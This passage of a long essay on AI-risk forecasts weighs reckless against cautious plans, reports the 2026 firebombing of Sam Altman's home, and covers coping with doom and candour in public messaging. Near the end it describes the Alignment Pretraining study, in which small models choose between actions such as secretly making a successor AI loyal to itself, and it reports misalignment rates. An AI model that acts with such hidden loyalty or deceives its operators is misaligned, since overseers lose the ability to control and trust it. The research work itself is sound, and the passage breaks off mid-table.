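At a threshold of 3, plan B is about 30 times as likely to succeed as plan A, because 3 is three of A's standard deviations above A's average but only 1.75 of B's standard deviations above B's average. Someone who had to choose between these two plans and knew the threshold was 3 should choose B.

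Few people who publish a p(doom) are in that position. The two plans are equally good when each has a 31% chance of success. If outcomes follow bell curves, a plan with a lower average and a wider spread can be the better bet only if the safer plan has less than a 50% chance of success. The AI safety leaders' median estimate implies a 75% chance of survival. Anyone who accepts that estimate, and expects ordinary efforts to produce that 75%, has no reason here to prefer the riskier plan.

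The table also treats all failures as equally bad. Plan B has an 11% chance of a result below −3, compared with 0.13% for plan A. This gap doesn't matter if everyone dies at any result below the threshold. In practice, a reckless plan can kill people, start a conflict or discredit a field without preventing the catastrophe, and people would have to live with the damage for the time they had left.

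### Mistakes about the odds

A desperate person may be wrong about where the threshold is. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that it is 3 and a 30% chance that it is 0. Plan A then succeeds about 15.1% of the time and plan B about 14.8%, so A is slightly better. If they were instead certain of a single threshold that gave A the same 15% chance, they would expect B to succeed 22% of the time. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about whether to gamble, and in this example allowing for doubt about the threshold favours the cautious plan.

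A commenter on Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* made a similar point about card games, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. If one of your outs is that the next few turns will go better than you fear, ordinary sensible play usually beats a desperate gamble. Ladish recommended "play to your outs" as advice on morale, but several commenters worried that it would encourage reckless plans. They pointed out that card players know which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI.

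In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky warned against the related mistake of acting as if a comforting but improbable assumption were true because one's plan needs it. One commenter recalled him saying that people can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. A plan that rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has at most a 0.8% chance of working. Someone used to taking each assumption for granted may still think the plan has a 20% chance.

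This seems to conflict with Forethought's advice to act as if one were optimistic about the other things that must go right. Ladish answered by distinguishing convenient assumptions from conditions that must hold for humanity to survive. If every route to survival requires governments to prevent a war over AI, a researcher loses nothing by planning for the case in which they do. But if a researcher assumes that advanced AI will be easy to correct, and only their own plan needs that to be true, they will overlook better plans that would work without it.

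### Harm to other people's efforts

A plan that fails can also ruin options that its author never knew about. At a threshold of 3, plan B's 4% chance of survival looks far better than plan A's 0.13%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else will find an approach that works half the time, and that attempting B would prevent this, for example by making governments refuse to work with the field. Not attempting B then gives a little over a 5% chance of survival, so B lowers the odds even though it appears to raise them. As one of Ladish's commenters noted, people can make this mistake without claiming that no better idea exists, just by forgetting to ask whether one does.

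Other people bear most of the harm, and many of them disagree with the forecast. Suppose someone who means to help carries out plan B, unasked, because they think the threshold is 3. If it is really 0, they lower everyone's chance of survival from 50% to 40%. With eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million more deaths on average.

The danger grows with the number of people who could act alone. If ten groups independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 15% chance of mistakenly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 80%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, and proposed that people in this position defer to what all of them would decide together. If nine other groups have had the chance to carry out a drastic plan and declined, that is evidence that the plan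 is bad.

Damaging plans are also much easier to carry out than helpful ones. The commenter who raised this with Ladish expected Ladish's post to do most readers good, but feared that a few exceptions could outweigh the benefit. If one dangerous plan undoes the work of 50 useful ones, a message that inspires 98 useful plans and two dangerous ones does slightly more harm than good. Ladish agreed the concern was legitimate, but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. But the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, so the example is only partly reassuring.

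Another commenter's advice was to avoid anything questionable or too complicated, and instead to promote alignment research, persuade friends and volunteer on existing projects.

### Lawful long shots

Some lawful plans also have a wide range of possible results. One is to rely entirely on automated alignment research, in which AI systems work out how to make more powerful AI systems safe. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that hoped to solve alignment within four years, largely by building an automated researcher. It disbanded the team in 2024.

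The case for using AI to do safety research is that few people do this work now, while a company could run many thousands of copies of a capable AI researcher. As AI became more dangerous, it would also become more useful for this work. The main objection is that people would have to judge research done by systems they don't yet have reason to trust. If the results looked good but contained a serious flaw, developers would feel reassured and build something more powerful. The same systems could also speed up the research that makes AI dangerous.

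Another long shot is an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. It would help however hard alignment turns out to be, because nobody would have to solve it by a deadline set by competing companies. Enforcement might be feasible, since very few firms can make the most advanced chips. But if only careful countries respected the halt, careless ones would take the lead. And if chips and methods kept improving during the halt, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended.

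People disagree about which course is the gamble. Soares regards continued development as reckless. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% may think a halt is reckless because it would delay new medicines. A strict halt also conflicts with the plan to automate alignment research, which needs more capable AI than exists now, because it would stop anyone from building that AI.

Long odds can be a good reason for one person to try something unusual, but they are a bad reason for everyone to try the same thing, because staking everything is more dangerous when a whole field does it. If 20 researchers each devote their careers to a different idea with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one idea works. If all 20 instead join one project and double its chance of success, that chance is still only 10%.

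These plans still differ from drastic acts by individuals. Governments have to agree to a treaty, and a research programme needs funders and staff, so critics have a chance to find mistakes before the plan does damage. People can also reverse a bad policy.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. It set a gate on fire, and nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

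Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the complaint alleges that he travelled to California to kill Altman and carried a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. The explosives charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and is presumed innocent unless convicted.

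Between January and March he had published six long essays online. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", which warned that AI would destroy humanity and praised a "warrior" who is willing to die and kill for ideas. In December he had written on PauseAI's public chat server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. Newsday (2026), however, quotes his lawyer as saying that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger, and that a mental health crisis explained his actions.

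The court has heard some evidence for such a crisis. At a bail hearing in May, the defence said the defendant had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that the defendant had planned for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill, but kept him in custody to protect the public.

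*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for an unidentified woman who might have helped the man accused of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. His lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. As of that report, the judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

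PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and said "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for." It said the suspect had joined its chat server about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. Stop AI, a separate protest group, denied involvement and said it "seeks to protect human life." Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports a similar condemnation from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

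### The dispute over responsibility

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* called these condemnations commendable and apparently sincere, but argued that they don't follow from the movement's own beliefs. It argued that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, must accept more extreme measures as the expected harm grows. If petitions and elections fail while companies keep building AI, someone who expects extinction and reasons consistently would, on this argument, have "no logical ceiling on justified action".

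That conclusion depends on two assumptions besides the forecast: that only consequences matter, and that violence would make catastrophe less likely. On most moral views, trying to kill people is wrong even when the attacker expects good to come of it. The usual exception for self-defence doesn't apply, because it covers an immediate attack that nothing else can stop. Here the threat is a disputed forecast about what a company might build, and legislatures, courts and voters can still act.

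PauseAI's statement took this moral position when it said that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe. Some earlier replies relied more on practical arguments. In 2022, Ladish answered a question about violence by saying that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". Yudkowsky wrote that he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that no such act would. Neither answer settles The Dossier's question, because a desperate reader may believe they have found the exception. A firm rule against violence allows no exceptions. Utilitarians have reason to adopt one too, since people who believe they have found an exception are usually judging their own plan, in the state of mind most likely to mislead them.

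The practical argument against violence is still strong. An attack on one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors. In the earlier example of ten companies, closing one completely would barely lower the total risk. Violence would also make it harder for peaceful campaigners to get a hearing. The Dossier's article, for example, used one man's alleged crime to discredit a whole movement. If violence cut the chance of a treaty from 25% to 20%, the forecaster who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe with a treaty and 60% without one would have to raise their overall estimate from 50% to 52%.

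It remains unclear whether forecasts of extinction contributed to the attack. The suspect wrote about extinction, but his lawyer blames psychosis, and Altman at first connected the attack with a critical magazine profile of him. Any or all of these could have contributed. Two days later, someone in a car apparently fired a gun outside the house. The Dossier counted this as a second attack on Altman, but Hoodline (2026) reported that, according to police, OpenAI had told investigators that the incident appeared unrelated to him.

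Millions of people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and very few have become violent, so such forecasts are unlikely to have a large general effect on violence. They could still slightly raise the risk of rare attacks, but a single case can't show whether they do. PauseAI warned that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. The case can't confirm that explanation either, especially since the suspect had been a member of PauseAI's chat server for about two years.

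## Staying motivated at long odds

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe and rejects drastic plans still has to find the motivation for ordinary work. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published advice for people in this position on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. His essay, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", proposed log-odds as a measure of progress.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

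Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He advised people to stop setting their hearts on survival and to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity" instead. He defined dignity as log-odds of survival, so pursuing it should involve the same work as pursuing survival, and he wanted to change only how the goal felt.

A researcher who thinks survival is almost impossible can do a year of good work and still expect to fail, because survival is all or nothing. But the same work can add a little to humanity's dignity. Yudkowsky's example was Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected Olah's research to produce, at best, a speculative warning that an AI might be planning to deceive its operators, and expected managers to ignore it. But he thought humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had given the warning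 than if nobody had tried.

His one hope was that he might turn out to be wrong about AI in some way that made the problem easier, but he told readers not to count on this. People could take advantage of such an error only if they had kept working sensibly until then.

Yudkowsky didn't ask people to work as hard as they could regardless of the odds. He had tried hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%. When he later thought it was close to zero, he was taking some time off. This fits the logistic curve, on which the same effort raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50%.

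The essay's April Fool's Day date confused many readers. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is a joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before casting doubt on his own answer. In a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a commenter explained that only the title and this final exchange were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Its researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. In a survey the year before, five of them put the probability of a bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

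### Giving up or playing on

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay reacted in opposite ways. One swore at the idea, called it emotionally equivalent to giving up, and expected to fight much harder for a future they wanted than for dignity. Another had assumed that experts would save the world, and decided after reading the essay to try to solve alignment themselves. A computer science student at MIT, who was choosing a career along with two friends, reported that the essay had convinced two of the three not to work on AI safety. Someone replied that many researchers thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, and that the students shouldn't treat him as representing the entire field. These comments describe intentions, and nobody seems to have checked what the writers did next.

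In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked its name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, which suggested to him people who have stopped fighting. He preferred to think of a losing card player still looking for an out, a card that could win the game. Imagining a glorious future also motivated him. At the time he knew of no outs for AI, so playing to them would mostly mean searching for promising ideas and talented people to work on them.

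Commenters had other objections to his slogan besides the worry that it would encourage reckless plans. One doubted that it would work for a group, because 100 people playing to different outs would often get in each other's way. Another pointed out that it doesn't account for the harm a drastic measure would do. Raising the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might justify a lot of suffering, but raising it by 0.02 points might not, even though either could be somebody's best out.

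One commenter defended Yudkowsky's wording by arguing that people can still tell which plan is more dignified when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival near zero. The commenter compared this to tidying up code when you don't know where the bugs are.

Some people may need both attitudes at different times. One reader went through a period of mourning in 2017 and thought it important, but didn't want to be in mourning while doing daily tasks.

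### Changing one's psychology, beliefs or goals

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's essay as a response to a common human failing, which is that when no option has a decent chance of success, people often do nothing instead of trying the option most likely to work. People could overcome this by changing their psychology so that long odds no longer stop them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could also persuade themselves that their plan will probably work, or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed.

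The case against changing one's beliefs is that beliefs are connected, so one comforting assumption can lead a researcher to misjudge which companies are dangerous and which research matters. Changing the goal should do less damage, but only if the new goal leads to the same actions. The ordinary meaning of "dignity" could prevent that. A person who wants to look noble in defeat might issue a dramatic warning instead of doing tedious work that would help more, although Yudkowsky's definition rules this out.

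People can also look for work with better odds. MIRI (2024) announced it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority. This is a change of belief too, but the evidence can justify it if the new plan is more promising.

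### Later advice

Within two weeks of Yudkowsky's essay, on 13 April 2022, a LessWrong user called Ruby published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. AI companies had published impressive results around the same time, and many readers were alarmed. The guide advised them to form their own view of the danger and find their own way of living with it, without losing touch with reality. It also advised them to be gentle with themselves, accept that they might not be able to contribute yet, and avoid rash or unilateral action. Ruby argued that there was time for this because even the most worried forecasters expected AGI to be years away, not weeks.

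The guide also assumes that readers can judge the arguments for themselves. One layperson replied that they had followed the subject for a long time and still couldn't. Many people on the site seemed to be telling this reader to quit their job and borrow money for a machine learning degree, and the reader had no way of knowing whether that advice was right. Others answered that the degree was unnecessary and that grants were available for retraining. A second reader felt equally stuck, and suspected that reading the right blogs could have made climate change or hyperinflation seem just as urgent.

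Ruby wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) after deciding that the first guide was not a full answer. By then Ruby had a baby daughter and doubted that the child would live to be a teenager. Ruby now advised feeling grief and fear without fighting them, continuing to enjoy family life, and working on in case of a lucky surprise, which Ruby guessed might have a 3% or 5% chance.

This advice draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate painful feelings while acting on what they value. A 2015 meta-analysis by A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials with 1,821 patients and found an average benefit of 0.57 standard deviations over control groups. It found no clear advantage over established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The patients had mental disorders or physical illnesses, so the result is only weak evidence on whether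 the therapy would help healthy researchers work more.

Ruby also described being tempted to adopt a higher p(doom) than the evidence supported. Certainty can be easier to bear than doubt, and bad news hurts less to someone who has already given up hope. If other people feel the same temptation, some very high estimates may be partly a way of coping.

Ruby published *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* at the same time. It comments on other people's essays, including Ladish's and one by the writer TurnTrout, who argued against using dignity points for motivation. An earlier compilation, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023), sorts such essays by whether they mainly concern wellbeing or determination. Advice can help with one and not the other. For example, advice that helps a person sleep may also help them feel better about leaving the field.

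*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. It argues that the AI risk community has spent about two decades frightening people into action. On this view, fear makes sense in a short emergency such as a house fire, but when the danger unfolds over decades, it exhausts people long before they find a way out. The essay recommends agreeing on a good future to aim for. It also speculates that some people's sense of doom expresses distress from early childhood, and admits that this would be hard to disprove.

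A commenter objected to the date because most people they knew with short timelines thought the most likely period was around 2032 to 2037, so those people would learn little from reaching 2028 safely. The essayist saw another difficulty. If a frightening forecast fails, its supporters can say that the warning worked. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, though, few people would say the situation still feels the way it did in 2025.

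Yudkowsky gave shorter advice in a later post, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. When journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he usually tells them that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He doubted that a fuller answer would help. One reader objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do, particularly for people whose sense of purpose depends on leaving something behind. The reply in the comments was that they could start with "Stay still, die quietly", which is at least better than going crazy, and replace it once they found a better plan.

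This assumes that people have a good deal of control over how they react. Another reader had been sleeping badly and didn't know why until their girlfriend suggested that the cause might be their bedtime reading, *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. The reader slept well again after they stopped reading it at bedtime. Avoiding drama would not have helped, because this reader had not noticed being upset.

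### What psychology suggests

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing these approaches among AI researchers. The closest evidence comes from people with more ordinary goals.

The psychologist John Atkinson proposed in 1957 that the pull of a task depends on how much a person wants to achieve things (M), the probability of success (P), and the pride they would take in succeeding. People take more pride in harder tasks, so he set the pride equal to 1 − P, which gives

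motivation = M × P × (1 − P).

If motivation is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success, it peaks when P is 50%. At 0.1%, it is about 1/250 of the peak. The same formula gives the slope of the logistic curve, but that slope measures how much effort achieves rather than how much people want to make the effort. In a 1958 experiment, Atkinson told female students that they had a 1 in 20, 1 in 3, 1 in 2 or 3 in 4 chance of winning a small cash prize. They performed best at the intermediate odds.

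The theory also predicts that people who fear failure more than they want success will find middling odds the most unpleasant. They will prefer tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible, since failing at a nearly impossible task is no disgrace. A goal that makes defeat honourable might therefore attract some people to hopeless projects for the wrong reason, which is that they can fail without shame.

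Later research on goals casts doubt on Atkinson's claim that motivation peaks at middling odds. In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of studies and concluded that people with harder goals usually perform better, until they reach the limit of their ability or lose commitment to the goal. Atkinson's formula also leaves out the stakes, because it values success only by the pride people take in achieving something difficult. Parents may search tirelessly for a treatment with a 5% chance of saving their child for reasons unrelated to pride.

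Breaking a remote goal into smaller ones has better support. In 1981, Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk gave children who struggled with arithmetic 42 pages of subtraction problems to work through over seven sessions. Some children aimed to finish six pages per session, and others aimed to finish all 42 by the end. The first group learned far more and became more confident, while the distant goal had no detectable effect. Yudkowsky's dignity points divide up survival in a similar way, but nobody can measure how much an alignment paper adds to humanity's log-odds, whereas the children could count their pages. A researcher might do better with a goal such as finishing one experiment by Friday.

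Low expectations can also help some people perform well. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied defensive pessimists, who expect to do badly despite past success and use their anxiety to prepare. In a 1986 experiment, defensive pessimists who were told that, given their grades, they should do well on a set of puzzles did worse than those who received no encouragement. Reassuring an anxious researcher could likewise make their work worse. But defensive pessimists have succeeded before, and they think through what could go wrong so that they can prevent it. Someone who expects every plan to fail has no reason to prepare. The strategy may also be harmful over time, since a 1989 follow-up by Cantor and Norem found that students who used it had more psychological symptoms than optimists.

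Gabriele Oettingen's research suggests that daydreaming about a good future can reduce effort. In a 1991 study, she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss programme. After a year, women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kg more than those who hadn't, but women with the most positive daydreams about being slim had lost about 11 kg less than those with more negative ones. The study was small and could not show cause. In a 2011 experiment, however, Heather Kappes and Oettingen asked some participants to daydream about the coming week going well, and they felt less energetic and got less done than a comparison group. If Ladish only daydreamed about his glorious future, it might have the same effect on him, but he also told readers to face the odds.

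Facing the odds can weaken people's commitment. In experiments by Oettingen and colleagues (2001), students imagined getting something they wanted and then thought about what stood in the way. Those who expected to succeed became more committed, while the others became less committed. If AI researchers react the same way, those who face a 3% chance of survival will tend to leave unless they have another goal they expect to reach.

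## Candour and softened messages about AI risk

A researcher who has found a way to keep working despite poor odds of success still has to decide what to tell other people. Suppose she privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and a senator asks how worried he should be. Saying 5% would be a lie, but she could decline to give a number, or talk only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, which worries her much less. She can say any of this calmly or with obvious dread.

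Hardly anyone defends giving a false estimate of the risk. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to withhold an estimate, to choose which true things to stress, or to choose a particular tone. These choices can also mislead. A senator who is told only true things could still leave a meeting wrongly thinking that bioweapons are the speaker's main worry.

### The case for candour

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever your intentions. They criticised people in AI safety who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop but publicly supported milder measures because they thought stopping was politically impossible. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They accused Paul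 Christiano of "the loudest silence" on whether development should stop.

One reader replied that people don't normally call this lying, and that promoting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That seems right, as long as the campaigner doesn't hide their preference for $20.

The reply doesn't address the effect of many people keeping quiet at once. Leahy and Alfour complained that they were often told they held a minority view, partly because people who agreed with them wouldn't say so in public. If 60 of 100 researchers want a halt but only five admit it, officials will think a halt is a fringe idea, and the other 55 will have even more reason to stay silent.

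Reassurance can also reach people it wasn't meant for. A researcher may play down the danger to avoid discouraging new recruits, but AI developers can hear the same message and repeat it to politicians. Leahy and Alfour said that Dario Amodei had used responsible scaling policies to make a moratorium look extreme, and that companies racing to build AGI used such arguments against them. If developers believe the reassurance themselves, they may build something more dangerous than they otherwise would have dared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave a related warning in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He saw a real risk that many people in AI safety were too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

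MIRI made bluntness its official policy in May 2024. Its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring advice to be more diplomatic:

- Many organisations already offered a moderate message, and some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, so few people were making the blunt case.
- Audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
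- Politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their children's.

MIRI accepted that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while. It expected to keep a reputation for honesty in return.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) offered some evidence that bluntness works. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but they softened their message, and the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

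Soares also said that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. People can also endorse a book because they think its subject is important, without accepting its forecast. The endorsements show that a very blunt message doesn't put off every serious reader, but not that it persuades more people than a milder one would.

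Soares uses "courage" to mean plainly naming what you think the main problem is, which you can do politely. He approves of explaining your view to a senator, saying that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to work together on other things. He objects to people who think the danger is large but say that AI deserves attention "even if" the chance of disaster is very small. Another commenter added a practical objection, that people hear this argument about many subjects and have learned to ignore it.

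### The case for restraint

The main practical argument for restraint is that people who speak bluntly about AI risk may lose influence over laws that would help. SB 1047 was a Californian bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought the veto proved Soares wrong, since the bill had been slightly too controversial even without such language.

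Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, which suggested to Soares that politicians hadn't understood what the danger was. He thought asking only for annual reports made people doubt that anyone seriously expected extinction. He admitted that the veto couldn't settle his disagreement with his friend, because it fitted both their theories.

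In the comments, a critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate. He thought SB 1047 had been neutral at best for that debate, because it gave the impression that annual reports could deal with the problem. The critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Whether the softer language was a mistake therefore depends partly on how much good a modest law would have done.

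The same critic thought officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that officials had been receptive since 2023, and that blunt people had helped by showing them evidence of AI systems misbehaving. Nobody has compared blunt and softened messages on similar officials at the same time.

Some people sound less certain than Soares because they are less certain. Soares suggested that researchers who can't decide whether the risk is nearer 25% or 90% come across as vague, when they could say with confidence that the race to superintelligence is reckless. A commenter who took the 25% view seriously objected that a campaign to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so he couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how. He compared this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end, which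 was right in a sense, though a great deal depended on what replaced it.

Another participant replied that many people who wish companies would stop, but distrust the available ways of making them stop, end up telling outsiders only that stopping is naive and never mention the wish. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that this was an easy mistake and said he was trying to express the wish more consistently.

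Soares finds that people take a danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and isn't ashamed of believing in it. A critic objected to this tone because listeners who haven't thought about AI may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may not feel free to ask why they should believe the danger is real. Speakers can be confident without suggesting that everyone else must already agree, and Soares accepted that they should consider what their audience believes.

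Concern for morale and recruitment justifies careful wording more than it justifies hiding a forecast. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" essay reportedly put two MIT students off the field, and a gentler version might have kept them. But if a recruiter thinks the work will almost certainly fail and lets a student believe otherwise, the student is choosing a career on false information. Recruits who discover what their employer thinks may also stop trusting its other reassurances.

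Avoiding false precision is a better reason to withhold a number. Many researchers' answers seem to change with the wording of the question, so someone who says "10%" might have said "5%" if asked differently, while listeners may assume a calculation produced the figure. A speaker can reasonably decline to give a number and explain why, but it is misleading to then imply that the danger is negligible.

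### "You will be OK"

Another reason for restraint is to protect readers who are already anxious. Around New Year 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, published *You will be OK* on LessWrong. He was worried about young people on the site after reading a post by someone turning 20 who thought an AI apocalypse was probable.

Barak argued that societies should prepare even for unlikely catastrophes, but that individuals should focus on the futures they can influence. In his view, people with some control over a danger should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then stop thinking about it. He gave the same advice to people who work on reducing AI risk, both for their mental health and because constant worry would make them worse at their jobs.

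His argument can be put mathematically. Let X be the probability of a catastrophe that you can't affect. Suppose that one career is worth a to you if there is no catastrophe, another is worth b, and both are worth c if there is one. The expected advantage of the first career is

(1 − X)a + Xc − (1 − X)b − Xc = (1 − X)(a − b).

Unless catastrophe is certain, the career that is better without one is better overall. The formula gives the same choice whether the probability of catastrophe is 10% or 90%, so someone who rejects Barak's optimism can still take his advice.

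The formula doesn't cover choices between options that would differ in value even if there were a catastrophe. A commenter who had worked with hospice patients gave the example of putting family before career in the short term. Time with family is valuable whether or not a catastrophe follows, while years of training may be useful only if there isn't one. For choices like these, X matters, and an overoptimistic forecast could lead someone to choose badly.

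Many readers objected to the title, so Barak added an explanation on 1 January. He meant it partly as a prediction, that AI would most likely improve life enormously for most people, and partly as a working hypothesis, that people should live day to day as if they will be OK. He did not mean that every reader would be fine or that anyone could guarantee a good outcome. He conceded that a more accurate title would have said he believed readers would "most likely" be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption, but he kept the original because it was shorter.

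Some readers still disliked the combination of a prediction and a working hypothesis. One pointed out that "you will be OK" is a claim of fact, and being useful doesn't make a belief more accurate. Another noted that an unlikely outcome can still deserve a lot of thought, since most smokers don't die of lung cancer but people avoid smoking because of that risk. Barak replied that he had recommended precautions wherever people have some control.

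Several young readers said Barak had misunderstood what frightened them. They feared unemployment as well as extinction, and nobody could tell them which career to prepare for. One, who worked at MIRI, wrote that experts as distinguished as Barak made very different predictions, so an ordinary person couldn't know whom to trust. Barak's repeated admission that the future was hard to predict didn't help, because "the uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." After a long exchange, Barak agreed that he had addressed only some of people's worries, and perhaps not the most important ones.

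Others distrusted the source. A reader who felt adrift compared Barak, who had savings and a well-paid job at a leading AI company, to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach not to worry about an approaching tsunami. Barak answered that no hill is high enough to protect anyone from extinction, and that he was standing on something more like a two-inch mound of sand. But he accepted that an established professor is more secure against unemployment than a student. Another commenter suspected that AI companies attract and keep optimists, whether or not the optimism is justified. If so, Barak's forecast could be sincere but too hopeful.

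Barak's post shows that a message can mislead even when the optimism behind it is sincere. The text was full of warnings about the risks, but the title was more reassuring than his actual view. The addendum makes the message honest, and one critic of the title broadly agreed with the longer wording. But that wording is much less comforting to readers who don't share his forecast.

Barak's practical advice was easier to accept than his prediction. One participant thought it more likely than not that AGI would kill everyone, but had found that feeling this deeply made him much less effective at preventing it. The writer whose post had worried Barak said it wasn't meant to express resignation, and that people can take the danger seriously and still be productive and happy. Barak agreed with both. He could have given readers like these the advice without the prediction.

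### Forecasts as training data

AI systems also learn from what people write about them. In pretraining, the first stage of making a large language model, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If most of that text describes AI systems as deceitful and power-seeking, a model that is told to act as an AI assistant might behave that way. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. If it happens, warnings about AI could help cause the behaviour they describe.

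Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One used ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most material about AI, as well as negative stories about other intelligent machines and creatures. The last two used ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

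The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Some scenarios came from articles and similar material, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so that the researchers could see whether the lessons carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

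| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
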